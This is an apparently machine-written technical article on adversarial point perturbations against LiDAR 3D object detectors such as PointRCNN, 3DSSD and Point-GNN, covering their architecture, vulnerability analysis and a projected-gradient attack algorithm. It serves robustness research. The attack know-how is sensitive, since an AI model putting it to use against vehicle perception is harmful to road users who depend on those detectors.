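# Adversarial point perturbations against point-based and graph neural network LiDAR detectors

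## How LiDAR detectors read points, and what an attack changes

An adversarial point perturbation is a set of small displacements of the points in a LiDAR scan, chosen so that a 3D object detector fails on the altered scan. LiDAR (light detection and ranging) is the laser scanner that many self-driving cars carry. A 3D object detector is the neural network that turns each scan into a list of cars, pedestrians and cyclists with their positions. Point-based detectors compute features directly on the points, and graph-based detectors first connect nearby points with edges. Both kinds take exact coordinates as input, so moving points by a few centimetres might affect their output.

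### The scan

A LiDAR sends out laser pulses in a fixed pattern of directions and times the echoes. Each echo gives the distance along one ray, which determines one point in space, usually recorded with the intensity of the reflected light. The list of points from one scan is called a point cloud. It has no natural order, follows no regular grid and covers only the surfaces that face the sensor. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *3DSSD*, count about 40,000 points in one frame of nuScenes, a common driving dataset.

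The number of LiDAR points on an object falls quickly with distance. The rays leave the sensor at fixed angles, so the gaps between them widen in proportion to distance, and a surface twice as far away returns roughly a quarter as many points. A nearby car may have hundreds of points and a distant pedestrian only a handful.

### Boxes and scores

For each object, the detector outputs a class, a confidence and a box. The box has seven parameters, $(x, y, z, h, w, l, \theta)$, which give its centre, its height, width and length, and its heading on the ground. To compare a predicted box with the one a human annotator drew, evaluators compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

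KITTI, the oldest of the datasets used here, requires an IoU of 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian or cyclist. The car threshold is strict. For a car with the median KITTI dimensions, 3.88 m long and 1.63 m wide, a sideways error of 29 cm lowers the IoU to 0.7 even if the predicted box has the right size and heading.

Average precision (AP) summarises a detector's performance on one class. Evaluators go through its boxes from most to least confident, marking each as correct if it matches an object that no earlier box has matched. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP averages precision over the range of recall, and mAP is the mean AP across classes.

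Detectors differ in clean accuracy, so Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, compare them by mAP ratio, which is mAP under attack divided by mAP on clean scans. In one of their tests, the mAP of PointPillars, a pillar-based detector, fell from 67.22% to 4.89%, a ratio of about 7.3%. A detector with low mAP on clean scans can still have a high ratio, because the ratio measures only how much of that mAP remains under attack.

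Three datasets supply nearly all the numbers:

- KITTI has 7,481 annotated training scans and 7,518 test scans from a single 64-line LiDAR, with objects graded easy, moderate or hard by size, occlusion and truncation.
- The Waymo Open Dataset, which *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) introduced, holds 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each, and its several LiDARs together give a denser point cloud than KITTI's.
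- nuScenes, from Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from a car with one LiDAR, five radars and six cameras.

The nuScenes LiDAR has only 32 beams, and the benchmark matches boxes to objects by the distance between their centres, as the survey *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains. A box with a badly wrong heading can therefore still count as a match, and mAP on nuScenes measures something different from mAP on KITTI.

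### One scan through PointRCNN

PointRCNN rests on an operation that an earlier network, PointNet, introduced for unordered sets of points. Qi, Yi and colleagues (2017), in *PointNet++*, write it as

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \gamma\left(\max_{i} \, h(x_i)\right)$$

Here $h$ is a small neural network, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), that turns each point into a feature vector. The maximum runs over the points separately for each feature, and $\gamma$ is a second MLP. The order of the points does not affect the maximum. The maximum also discards most of the input, so the output depends only on the critical points, which are those that supply the largest value for at least one feature.

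PointNet++ applies this operation to small neighbourhoods, in a layer called set abstraction. The layer has three steps:

1. Farthest point sampling chooses the centres of the neighbourhoods. It starts from one point and keeps adding whichever point lies farthest from those already chosen.
2. A ball query collects the points within a fixed radius of each centre, up to a maximum number.
3. The layer subtracts the centre's coordinates from those of its neighbours and runs a small PointNet on the group, which yields one feature vector per centre.

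*PointRCNN* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2018) draws 16,384 points from each scan, repeating some if the scan has fewer. Four set abstraction layers reduce these to 4,096, 1,024, 256 and finally 64 centres, using neighbourhoods of several radii at each level. Four feature propagation layers then restore the dropped points. Each dropped point gets an average of the features of its nearest surviving points, weighted towards the closer ones, which is combined with the features it had before it was dropped. Each of the 16,384 points then has a feature vector that reflects its surroundings.

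The first stage uses these vectors to make rough boxes, called proposals. One output labels each point as foreground (inside some object) or background. Another predicts a box from each foreground point. To locate the box's centre, it divides the ground within 3 m of the point into half-metre bins along each axis, selects a bin and adds a fine correction. A car with 200 points thus produces up to 200 boxes, most of them nearly identical. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. At most 100 proposals go on to the second stage.

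The second stage enlarges each proposal by 1 m, gathers the points inside and samples 512 of them. It then transforms their coordinates into the proposal's frame, with the origin at the box centre and one axis along the heading. Three more set abstraction layers reduce the points to a single vector, from which the network computes a confidence score and a corrected box.

When Shi and colleagues removed the change of frame, AP on cars of moderate difficulty fell from 77.67 to 13.68. The second stage depends on where points lie relative to the proposal, so an attack that disturbs the first stage also worsens the frame used in the second. The second stage also cannot refine a box for an object if the first stage makes no proposal near it.

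### What 3DSSD leaves out

Yang and colleagues built 3DSSD for speed. They timed their own reproduction of PointRCNN and found that set abstraction in the first stage took 40 ms, feature propagation 14 ms and refinement 35 ms. 3DSSD drops the last two and predicts boxes in a single stage, directly from the points kept after sampling.

That makes sampling critical, because an object that loses all its points on the way down can no longer be detected. Farthest point sampling spreads its picks over space, and most of space in a street scene is road and other background. With 512 surviving points per nuScenes scan, only 51.8% of objects kept even one point. Yang and colleagues therefore changed the distance that the sampling uses:

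$$C(A, B) = \lambda L_d(A, B) + L_f(A, B)$$

$L_d$ is the distance between points $A$ and $B$ in space, $L_f$ is the distance between their learned features, and $\lambda$ balances the two. Road points have similar features, so the new rule skips most of them. With 1,024 points kept, the share of objects that still had at least one point rose from 65.9% to 89.2%. But keeping too few background points made it harder to tell objects from background, so 3DSSD selects half its points with each rule.

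The last layer shifts the feature-sampled points towards the centres of their objects, gathers the features around each shifted point and predicts a box there. The network takes 38 ms per KITTI scan, compared with 100 ms for PointRCNN. PointRCNN samples points by their coordinates alone, but 3DSSD also uses learned features, so an attacker who displaces points and alters features early in the network could in principle also change which points reach the box predictor.

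### The same scan through Point-GNN

Point-GNN (Shi and Rajkumar, 2020) builds one graph and keeps it throughout. To limit the graph's size, it first thins the scan with a grid of cells, which it uses only for this step. For the car model, the cells are 0.8 m wide in training and 0.4 m in use. Each remaining point becomes a vertex, and a small PointNet computes its starting state from all the raw points within 1 m, so the graph still includes detail from the full scan. An edge joins any two vertices less than 4 m apart. A separate model for pedestrians and cyclists uses finer cells and edges of up to 1.6 m.

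The network then passes messages along the edges for three rounds. If vertex $i$ has position $x_i$ and state $s_i$, one round computes

$$\Delta x_i = \mathrm{MLP}_h(s_i)$$

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}_f([x_j - x_i + \Delta x_i,\; s_j])$$

$$s_i^{\text{new}} = \mathrm{MLP}_g\big(\max_j e_{ij}\big) + s_i$$

The message $e_{ij}$ combines a neighbour's relative position with its state. The vertex keeps the largest value of each feature across its neighbours, as in PointNet, and adds the result to its old state. One round of message passing raised moderate car AP on KITTI's validation scans from 64.42 to 77.89, while three rounds raised it only slightly further, to 78.34. A message covers at most 4 m per round, so with three rounds and the initial 1 m radius, a displaced point can affect a vertex up to about 13 m away. Determining how strongly it does so requires a mathematical analysis of message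 passing.

Shi and Rajkumar added the offset $\Delta x_i$ to deal with small movements. If a vertex shifts slightly, the relative coordinates of all its neighbours change together even though the local shape has not changed. The network can learn an offset that cancels the shift, and in their plots the offsets pull vertices towards the centres of vehicles. The benefit in accuracy was slight, and in the full system moderate AP was marginally lower with the offset (78.34) than without it (78.40). Shi and Rajkumar did not test the offset against deliberate displacements, which need not change all the relative coordinates together.

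After the last round, every vertex outputs class probabilities and a box, so a car with many vertices gets many overlapping boxes. Point-GNN merges them by taking their median, whereas ordinary NMS keeps the highest-scoring box. It scores the merged box by summing the confidences of the overlapping boxes, weighted by how well each box agrees with the median and by how much of the box the points fill. A few stray boxes have little effect on the median, so an attacker probably has to move a large share of the boxes to displace the final one, and corrupting the class probabilities may be easier.

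Shi and Rajkumar also measured the effect of sparsity by removing scan lines from KITTI's 64-line scans. Moderate car AP dropped from 78.34 to 69.02 with 32 lines, 50.23 with 16 and 21.00 with 8. Accuracy on objects near the sensor fell much less until only 8 lines remained. These networks therefore detect objects less accurately when there are few points per object, even without an attack.

### Voxels, pillars and the state of the field

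The alternative is to put the points on a grid first. *VoxelNet* (2017) set the pattern by applying a feature network to each voxel (a small 3D cell), then convolutions over the grid, then a network that proposes boxes. SECOND, a later voxel-based detector, skips empty voxels to save time. According to Zhang and colleagues, most current implementations start by simply averaging the points in each voxel.

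Pillar-based detectors divide the scene into vertical columns instead of cubes. Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018) introduced the design in *PointPillars* and ran it at 62 scans per second. *AFDet* (2020) reuses this encoder and describes how it works. The encoder assigns each point to a column by its $x$ and $y$ coordinates and expands the point's description to nine numbers. A linear layer and a maximum over the points reduce each column to one vector. The encoder then puts each vector back at its column's position on the ground plan to form an image with many channels. Ordinary 2D convolutions then process this image. Pillar encoders therefore contain a small PointNet, so detectors don't divide cleanly into those that read raw points and those that read a grid.

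In a grid-based detector, a point that moves within its cell changes only that cell's features. A point that crosses a boundary changes the features of two cells, but only after the detector reassigns points to cells (re-voxelization). PointRCNN and Point-GNN do not use cells to compute features, but each has a distance threshold, the ball radius in PointRCNN and the maximum edge length in Point-GNN.

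In 2020, point-based and graph-based detectors were more accurate than grid-based ones. On the KITTI test set, 3DSSD reached 79.57 AP on cars at moderate difficulty and Point-GNN reached 79.47, compared with 75.96 for SECOND and 74.31 for PointPillars. On nuScenes, 3DSSD had an mAP of 42.66, compared with 29.5 for PointPillars. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) write in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that grid-based methods now outperform the others on KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo, and run faster. The two recent detectors they tested, the pillar-based PillarNeSt and the voxel-based FocalFormer3D, have nuScenes mAPs of 66.9 and 70.5.

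Speed is part of the explanation. Farthest point sampling chooses each point based on all the previous ones, so it does not parallelise well. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey that classes Point-GNN as a point-based method, identifies sampling as the bottleneck for most such methods. Point-based detectors are also far less robust than grid-based ones on objects left with few points by occlusion or bad weather, according to *PDM-SSD* (2025), although they lose no spatial information to a grid. Work on them continues, and IA-SSD, for example, improved on 3DSSD's sampling by keeping more foreground points. But all four detectors that Chandorkar and colleagues attacked use voxels or pillars, so the 2026 results apply only indirectly to PointRCNN, 3DSSD and Point-GNN.

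### What the attacker may do

Write the scan as a set of points $p_1, \dots, p_N$. A point perturbation replaces each $p_i$ with $p_i + \delta_i$, subject to

$$\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

The budget $\epsilon$ is the greatest distance any one point may move, and the number of points stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tested budgets from 0.5 cm to 10 cm and stopped there because larger ones visibly deformed the objects. Ten centimetres is under 3% of the length of a typical car, but every point in the scan can move that far at once. The study also covers point removal, which deletes up to 2% of the points, and point addition, which inserts 164 into a KITTI scan.

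The attacker looks for the displacements within the budget that most increase the detection loss, the error measure that training tries to reduce. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the detector's structure and weights and can use them to compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to move each point to raise the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly computes this gradient and moves the points accordingly. The white-box attacks in Zhang and colleagues' study also use the true boxes, since the loss compares predictions against them. In the black-box setting, the attacker cannot compute the detector's gradient, but can send it scans and watch the outputs, or can try a transfer attack, computing the perturbation on a different model and hoping that it also works on the target.

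The definition does not specify how the points would be moved. It fits an attacker who can edit the data between sensor and detector. Zhang and colleagues argue that such perturbations are plausible even without an attacker, given range errors, rain and the motion of the car. These sources can produce displacements of this size, but they are much less likely to produce the same pattern. Sensor noise does not shift thousands of points in the combination that most degrades one particular network's output, and LiDAR errors are mostly along the ray, whereas $\delta_i$ can point in any direction.

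A successful attack can make the detector miss a real object, report an object that does not exist, or put the wrong box around a real one. Chandorkar and colleagues divide wrong boxes into errors of position, size and heading, because a planner that relies on the heading of the car ahead can go wrong even when the detection counts as correct. mAP can be the same for different outcomes. On KITTI, a car whose box has shifted 35 cm sideways counts as one missed car and one false car, just as if the detector had missed the car entirely and reported a nonexistent one somewhere else. Downstream software often discards low-confidence boxes, so Chandorkar and colleagues count an attack as successful when it pushes the confidence of a correct detection below 0.15. They leave out objects that the detector had already missed on the clean scan.

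## What the mathematics of these networks implies

A movement of 5 or 10 cm is small compared with a car, so if it makes a detector miss the car, something in the network must amplify it. PointRCNN, 3DSSD and Point-GNN share three operations that could do so: taking maxima over points, measuring coordinates from a nearby centre, and making all-or-nothing decisions about which points belong together. Some consequences of these operations can be proved from the definitions. Others are plausible but unproved, or depend on how steep the learned functions are, which has to be measured.

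### Displacement without amplification

Suppose a detector draws a perfect box around a car on the clean scan, and under attack each face of the box moves no further than the points do. For the median KITTI car (3.88 m long, 1.63 m wide and 1.5 m high), shifting every point 10 cm sideways lowers the IoU to 0.88. Pulling all six faces inwards by 10 cm lowers it to 0.72, which still passes the threshold of 0.7. For a pedestrian with the median dimensions that Shi and Rajkumar give (0.88 by 0.65 by 1.77 m), the same shrinkage lowers the IoU to 0.47, just under the threshold of 0.5.

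Predicted boxes have some error before any attack, so a smaller shift can be enough to push them below the overlap threshold. But if a perturbation budget of 10 cm or less removes most of a detector's car AP, either the boxes must be moving further than the points or the network's confidence scores for cars must be falling.

### Critical points

PointNet's output depends only on its critical points, and it needs at most $K$ of them, where $K$ is the number of pooled channels. For a set $S$ of $N$ points, the pooled value in channel $k$ is $u_k(S) = \max_i h_k(x_i)$, and a critical point is one that attains this maximum in some channel. Choosing one critical point for each channel gives at most $K$ points. Deleting all the others leaves every $u_k$, and therefore the output, unchanged.

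In the PointNet paper of 2016, Qi and colleagues also proved a converse for added points. Adding any number of points has no effect if each is at a position $p$ where $h_k(p) \le u_k(S)$ in every channel $k$. Moving a non-critical point amounts to deleting it and adding it elsewhere, so the move has no effect if the point lands in that region. An attacker therefore has to move a critical point or push some other point above the current maximum in at least one channel. If $h_k$ changes by at most $L$ per metre and a point is $m$ below the maximum, the point has to move at least $m/L$ metres to affect that channel.

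The bound of $K$ critical points is often too loose to rule out any point. Qi and colleagues used 1,024 points and 1,024 channels in their classification network, so the theorem alone would allow every point to be critical. In their visualisations of trained networks, the critical points formed a sparse skeleton of the object, but the theorem does not guarantee this. In Point-GNN's car model, each vertex takes a maximum over at most 256 neighbours during training, in 300 channels, so the theorem again allows every neighbour to be critical. A distant pedestrian may have only a handful of points, and quite possibly all of them are critical.

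### Maximum against mean

A network could also pool by averaging, $\bar u_k(S) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i h_k(x_i)$. The comparison rests on an elementary inequality for any two lists of numbers:

$$\left|\max_i a_i - \max_i b_i\right| \le \max_i |a_i - b_i|$$

If an attacker moves $m$ of the $N$ points by at most $\epsilon$ each, each value $h_k(x_i)$ changes by at most $L\epsilon$. The maximum can therefore change by up to $L\epsilon$ even if $m = 1$, while the mean can change by at most $\frac{m}{N} L\epsilon$. For a car with 200 points, moving one point can change the mean by at most 0.5% of the limit for the maximum.

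The maximum is easier to raise than to lower, because moving one point is enough to raise it. To lower it much, the attacker has to reduce the value of every point close to the maximum, since the maximum cannot fall below the largest value among the unmoved points. An attacker who can move only one point can lower the maximum by at most the difference between the largest and second-largest values.

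When all the points move, $m = N$ and both bounds equal $L\epsilon$. So this argument explains why a max-pooling network can be sensitive to a few points, but it doesn't explain sensitivity to a perturbation of the whole cloud, which is the attack at issue here.

Comparing whole feature vectors is less favourable to max pooling. For example, if $h_1(x)$ is a point's coordinate along the car and $h_2(x)$ is minus that coordinate, then with max pooling $u_1 + u_2$ is the length of the visible part of the car. The attacker can add 10 cm to this length by moving the front point 5 cm forwards and the rear point 5 cm backwards. With mean pooling, $u_1 + u_2$ is zero wherever the points are.

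The same happens whenever the per-point features are linear. Suppose the attacker wants to raise some weighted sum of the pooled channels. Let $G_i$ be the weighted sum of the gradients of those channels for which point $i$ is critical. To first order, the greatest possible increase is

$$\epsilon \sum_i \|G_i\| \ \text{ for the maximum}, \qquad \epsilon \left\|\sum_i G_i\right\| \ \text{ for the mean}$$

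The first is never smaller than the second, by the triangle inequality. Different points supply different channels, so the attacker can choose a separate direction for each group. This proof holds only for linear features. Trained networks are not linear, so experiments are needed to determine whether they behave this way.

The example also suggests that designers still use the maximum because it keeps extremes that an average blurs, and a detector needs those extremes to estimate where an object ends. Qi and colleagues compared the two on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-made shapes in 40 categories, and reported 87.1% classification accuracy with max pooling and 83.8% with average pooling.

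None of this shows that networks reading raw points must be fragile. Qi and colleagues also proved that a large enough PointNet can approximate any continuous function of a point set, using a network that imitates a voxel grid. Each channel measures how close the nearest point lies to one cell, with a function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. A network can therefore max-pool raw points and still have a small $L$ at this stage, although later layers could be steep. The size of the slopes depends on training.

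### Random noise and the worst case

Qi and colleagues argued that their theorem on critical points, together with the continuity of $h$, explains why PointNet is robust to moved, missing and extra points. Their tests supported this for random changes. Removing half the points lowered accuracy by 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose which points to keep. In a separate comparison, also with half the points missing, the accuracy of the voxel-based network VoxNet fell from 86.3% to 46.0%, while PointNet's fell by 3.7 percentage points. They also reported that PointNet tolerated Gaussian jitter. Its training had included jitter with a standard deviation of 0.02 on shapes scaled to a unit sphere, or about 4.5 cm along each axis on a car-sized object.

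PointNet++ gave similar results when trained with points dropped at random. Qi and colleagues found that its multi-scale version, trained this way, lost less than 1% in accuracy when they cut the input from 1,024 points to 256. A single-scale version trained without random dropping failed on sparse input. Shi and Rajkumar later gave robustness as their reason for using the maximum in Point-GNN, citing PointNet.

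Continuity is a weak guarantee, however. It ensures that some sufficiently small movement has a negligible effect, but not that 5 cm is small enough. And random jitter is a very inefficient attack, as a linear approximation shows. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to point $i$. Displacements $\delta_i$ change the loss by about $\sum_i g_i \cdot \delta_i$. If they are random, independent and of typical length $\epsilon$, most of the terms cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum is

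$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{3}} \sqrt{\sum_i \|g_i\|^2}$$

An attacker instead points each $\delta_i$ along $g_i$, so that the terms add up to $\epsilon \sum_i \|g_i\|$. If $n$ points have gradients of equal size and the rest have none, the attack is stronger than typical noise by a factor of $\sqrt{3n}$. This factor is about 4 for five points and about 24 for 200, so with 200 points, random jitter of 5 cm typically has no more effect than an adversarial movement of 2 mm. Unequal gradients reduce the factor, but it never falls below $\sqrt{3}$. The algebra is exact for a linear function, but for a real network it holds only over distances short enough that the gradients stay roughly constant.

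Classification experiments support this distinction. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, noted that PointNet's robustness tests had not covered deliberate changes. They optimised small point displacements to make PointNet assign a wrong class they had chosen, and succeeded every time. They minimised the total displacement without limiting how far each point could move, so their result cannot be converted directly into centimetres.

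Random resampling doesn't protect the network either. Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, attacked PointNet++ using a new random subset of points at every optimisation step, so that the attack wouldn't depend on any one subset. They then classified each altered object 16 times from randomly drawn points, for example 1,024 out of 10,000. When any wrong class counted as success, the attack succeeded in at least 98.75% of trials for all six object types. When the attack had to produce a specific wrong class, chosen at random, success varied widely by object. For one of their two PointNet++ models, it was 95% for airplanes and 16% for bottles.

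The theorem behind PointNet's robustness also revealed how strongly the network relies on its critical points, and later attacks exploited this, as Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues (2022) observe in *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification*. They cite one attack, designed to move as few points as possible, that selected almost exactly the critical points, as the argument about single points predicts. However, all these experiments used classifiers of single objects, while a detector must first find the objects in a street scene.

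### Relative coordinates

Set abstraction measures each point's position relative to the centre of its neighbourhood. Moving a point 5 cm shifts it by 10% of a 0.5 m neighbourhood radius, although the same movement is only 0.17% of a 30 m range. If the centre also moves 5 cm in the opposite direction, the relative position changes by 10 cm, or 20% of the radius.

These percentages alone prove nothing, because subtracting a fixed centre changes neither the length of a 5 cm displacement nor the derivative with respect to the point. The effect of the displacement depends on the slope that the network learns. When a point moves 5 cm, a feature that varies by one unit over 30 m changes by 0.0017, while one that varies by one unit over 0.5 m changes by 0.1, which is 60 times as much. Relative coordinates make the steeper kind of feature easy to learn, since the input covers only a short range and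 the layer is meant to describe fine shape. This argument is plausible but depends on training having produced such features. It is consistent with the finding of Zhang and colleagues that PointPillars was much less robust when its encoding included local offsets.

Subtracting the centre's coordinates also limits what an attacker can change. If all the points in a neighbourhood move together with their centre, their relative coordinates stay the same, so provably only differences between displacements can alter the local features. Shifting the whole car slightly therefore has no effect inside neighbourhoods that lie wholly on the car, but these neighbourhoods are strongly affected when adjacent points are pulled apart.

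### Sampling and grouping

The bounds so far assume that each layer works on the same points before and after the attack. PointRCNN and 3DSSD choose those points with farthest point sampling and distance thresholds, and the points that either method selects can change abruptly.

When every point moves by at most $\epsilon$, the distance between any two changes by at most $2\epsilon$. Suppose farthest point sampling runs on the original and perturbed clouds from the same starting point. The first time the two runs choose different points, those points' original distances to the set already chosen must be within $4\epsilon$ of each other, which is 20 cm for a budget of 5 cm. For example, if the sampler has chosen a point at the origin and compares candidates 10.00 m ahead and 9.92 m behind, it picks the one ahead. If the attacker moves both candidates 5 cm backwards, the distances become 9.95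 m and 9.97 m, and the sampler picks the one behind.

In this example the sampler would probably pick the remaining candidate next, so only the order would change. The final set is more likely to differ in the last few hundred choices, when many candidates are about equally far from the points already chosen. A nearby point on the same object may still replace the lost one with little effect, but an object with only two or three points has fewer substitutes. Experiments are needed to measure how often such changes cause a missed detection.

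For a ball query of radius $R$, the same reasoning shows that a point can enter or leave a neighbourhood only if its distance from the centre was originally within $2\epsilon$ of $R$. On a flat, evenly covered surface, 19% of the points in a neighbourhood of radius 0.5 m lie within 5 cm of its edge. An attacker could push all of these out without moving the centre.

When a neighbourhood loses a point, the effect need not shrink with the point's displacement. If the point was critical in some channel, that channel falls to the next largest value, even if the point crossed the boundary by only a millimetre. The network as a whole is therefore discontinuous, and no finite slope $L$ bounds the jump. Losing a point that was not critical in any channel changes nothing in that neighbourhood.

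Gradients contain no information about how a perturbation changes which points the network selects. Backpropagation treats the list of selected points as fixed, because the derivative of a hard selection is zero wherever it exists. PGD recomputes the selection at each step, so later steps account for any change, but the gradient cannot guide the attack towards one. Some changes will help the attack by chance and others will undermine it. An attacker who also searched over the possible selections might do more damage, so the damage from a gradient attack is only a lower bound on what the perturbation budget allows.

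### One edge in Point-GNN

Point-GNN's discrete operations happen once, when it builds the graph. Moving each vertex by at most $\epsilon$ can create or remove an edge only if the original distance between its two vertices was within $2\epsilon$ of the maximum edge length $r$. For the car model, where $r$ is 4 m, and a budget of 5 cm, that distance must be between 3.9 and 4.1 m.

Suppose two vertices are 3.93 m apart, and in some channel the message from $j$ to $i$ has the value 0.9 while the next largest message has 0.6. (The message values are invented, but the distances fit the car model.) The attacker moves each vertex 4 cm away from the other. They are now 4.01 m apart, beyond the 4 m limit, so the edge disappears and the maximum drops from 0.9 to 0.6. If the edge had survived, a network with a slope of 1 per metre would have changed the message by at most 0.08. Losing an edge can therefore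 have a larger effect than stretching it, but only if its message was the largest in some channel. On evenly covered ground, about 2.5% of a vertex's neighbours lie within 5 cm of the 4 m limit, a much smaller share than with a 0.5 m limit.

Down-sampling can weaken the attack. If the vertex is the average of five raw points in its grid cell, moving one of them by 5 cm moves the vertex by only 1 cm. Doing this at both ends of the edge in the example stretches it to 3.95 m, so the edge stays in the graph. But an attacker who moves all five points by 5 cm in the same direction moves the vertex by the full 5 cm. If the vertex is instead a single point selected from the cell, moving that point is enough. Down-sampling also does not protect the vertex's initial state, which Point-GNN computes by max pooling over all the raw points within 1 m.

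Point-GNN's learned offset $\Delta x_i$, which Shi and Rajkumar call auto-registration, can cancel part of the perturbation. If vertices $i$ and $j$ move by $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$, the relative position in the message changes by $\delta_j - \delta_i$. An ideal offset would change by $\delta_i$ and cancel the vertex's own movement. The neighbour's movement $\delta_j$ would remain, because all messages into $i$ share one offset and the neighbours can move in different directions. At best, the offset halves the bound on the change in relative position, from $2\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.

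The offset might also make the network more vulnerable, because the network computes it from the state $s_i$, which the attacker can alter through the raw points nearby. A wrong offset shifts the relative coordinates of every neighbour at once, and the architecture does not limit that shift to $\epsilon$. Only a test under attack could show which effect is larger.

### How far a disturbance travels

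After $T$ rounds of message passing, a disturbance can travel about $T \times r$ plus the radius of the initial neighbourhoods, which gives 13 m for the car model. The pedestrian and cyclist model has initial neighbourhoods with a radius of 0.4 m, so its reach is 5.2 m. A circle of 13 m radius covers about 530 square metres, while a car covers about 6. Most of the points that could in principle influence a car's box are therefore not on the car.

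Whether they do influence it depends on the strength of the disturbance at each step. Let $D_t$ be the largest change in any vertex's state after $t$ rounds. Suppose that the message network $\mathrm{MLP}_f$ changes by at most $a$ per metre of relative position and by at most $b$ per unit of state, and that the update network $\mathrm{MLP}_g$ changes by at most $c$ per unit. If the graph and the offsets stay the same, the inequality for maxima gives

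$$D_{t+1} \le (1 + bc)\, D_t + 2ac\,\epsilon$$

The $1$ comes from adding the old state, and $2\epsilon$ is the largest change in a relative position. With $bc = 1$, the bound on an initial disturbance doubles every round, so after three rounds it is 8 times as large, compared with 64 times for $bc = 3$. A variable offset adds another term to the growth factor.

The proven inequality gives only an upper bound on how much a disturbance grows. The actual growth depends on the trained weights and the scene. A disturbance passes through a maximum only if it changes the largest value, so a clear margin between the largest and second largest messages can stop it after a single step. On clean scans, one round of message passing was nearly as accurate as three, so a designer could cut the reach for cars from 13 m to 5 m with little loss of accuracy on such scans. Based on the mathematics alone, we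 can expect this to limit the attacker's options but can't predict by how much.

### Free coordinates in points and voxels

Moving $n$ points gives an attacker $3n$ coordinates to choose, so five points give 15. In a point-based detector, each of the five can have its own gradient if it is critical in some channel. Most voxel-based detectors start from the average of the points in each voxel instead. For a voxel $V$ with $n$ points and average $f_V$, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is

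$$f_V = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in V} p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_i} = \frac{1}{n} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_V}$$

The right-hand side is the same for every point in the voxel, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a gradient attack moves all of them in the same direction and cannot tailor the displacement to each point. If the five points share one voxel and stay in it, only their average affects the detector's output, so the attacker controls 3 numbers and the other 12 degrees of freedom have no effect. The proof covers detectors that average, but not PointPillars, whose encoder takes a maximum over learned features.

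This argument has two limits. First, five points that share a gradient can still all move by the full budget in the same direction, which moves their average by the full budget too. The attacker loses the ability to move them in separate directions, and how much that matters depends on how the gradients would have differed. Second, an object far from the sensor may have only one point in each occupied voxel, and five points in five voxels again give 15 free coordinates.

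Points can also move between voxels. In the standard version of SECOND, voxels measure 5 cm by 5 cm on the ground and 10 cm in height, so moving a point 5 cm along either ground axis takes it out of its voxel. After re-voxelization, the averages are taken over different sets of points, and the pattern that the attack computed may no longer apply. Zhang and colleagues note that without re-voxelization, the detector still receives the original positions of the occupied voxels, which reveal much of the object's shape. Gradients don't account for a point crossing a voxel boundary, just as they don't account for a change in a ball query. The shared gradient therefore limits how well PGD can target a voxel-based detector, but this doesn't prove that the detector would withstand an attacker who deliberately chose which points should change voxels.

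## Gradient attacks with full access to the detector

Gradient attacks on detectors grew out of attacks on classifiers. To make PointNet assign an object $x$ to a wrong class $t$, Xiang and colleagues looked in 2018 for new point positions $x'$ that minimised

$$f(x') + \lambda D(x, x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; 0\Big)$$

$Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, $D$ measures how far the points have moved, and $\lambda$ weights that distance. The first term falls to zero as soon as class $t$ has the highest score. The optimiser then reduces only the distance, moving the points back towards the original object until class $t$ scores just above the other classes.

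One scan can produce hundreds of overlapping boxes, so a detector has no single score for an attack to change. In *Adversarial point cloud perturbations against 3D object detection in autonomous driving systems*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2021) kept the two-part form and called it a dual loss, with one part to degrade the detections and the other to keep the change hard to see. They tested popular detectors on KITTI and reported that the attack succeeded in most cases, with large losses of accuracy.

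In *Navigating Threats*, Guesmi and Shafique (2024) give a loss of this type for the points of one target object. They call a proposal positive if its IoU with the true box and its confidence each exceed their own threshold. An attacker hides the object by making every positive proposal fail at least one of these tests.

A penalty on movement doesn't set how far the points move. One detector may fail after movements of 2 cm and another after 20 cm, and the attack then counts as a success on both. A more useful way to compare detectors is to give every attack the same limit on movement and measure how much each detector's performance drops. Zhang and colleagues did this in the study that provides most of the white-box evidence.

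### The algorithm

Zhang and colleagues start from a similar two-part objective. For a scan $X$ with true boxes $G$, they look for an altered scan $X_a$ that minimises

$$J(X_a, G) = -L_{det}(X_a, G) + \lambda D(X, X_a)$$

$L_{det}$ is the detection loss and $D$ is the $\ell_2$ norm of the displacements. $L_{det}$ has a minus sign in $J$, so minimising $J$ raises the detection loss. The attack is untargeted and changes only the points' coordinates, not their intensities.

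One iteration has three steps:

1. Run the detector on the current scan and backpropagate $J$ to the coordinates. This gives a gradient $\nabla_i J$ for each point.
2. Move each point a fixed distance $\alpha$ against its gradient: $\hat p_i = p_i^{t} - \alpha \, \nabla_i J / \|\nabla_i J\|_2$.
3. If $\hat p_i$ lies further than $\epsilon$ from the point's original position $p_i$, pull it back along the straight line between them: $p_i^{t+1} = p_i + \epsilon \, (\hat p_i - p_i) / \|\hat p_i - p_i\|_2$. Otherwise leave it where it is.

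The third step, which Zhang and colleagues call clipping, enforces the budget for every point separately, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

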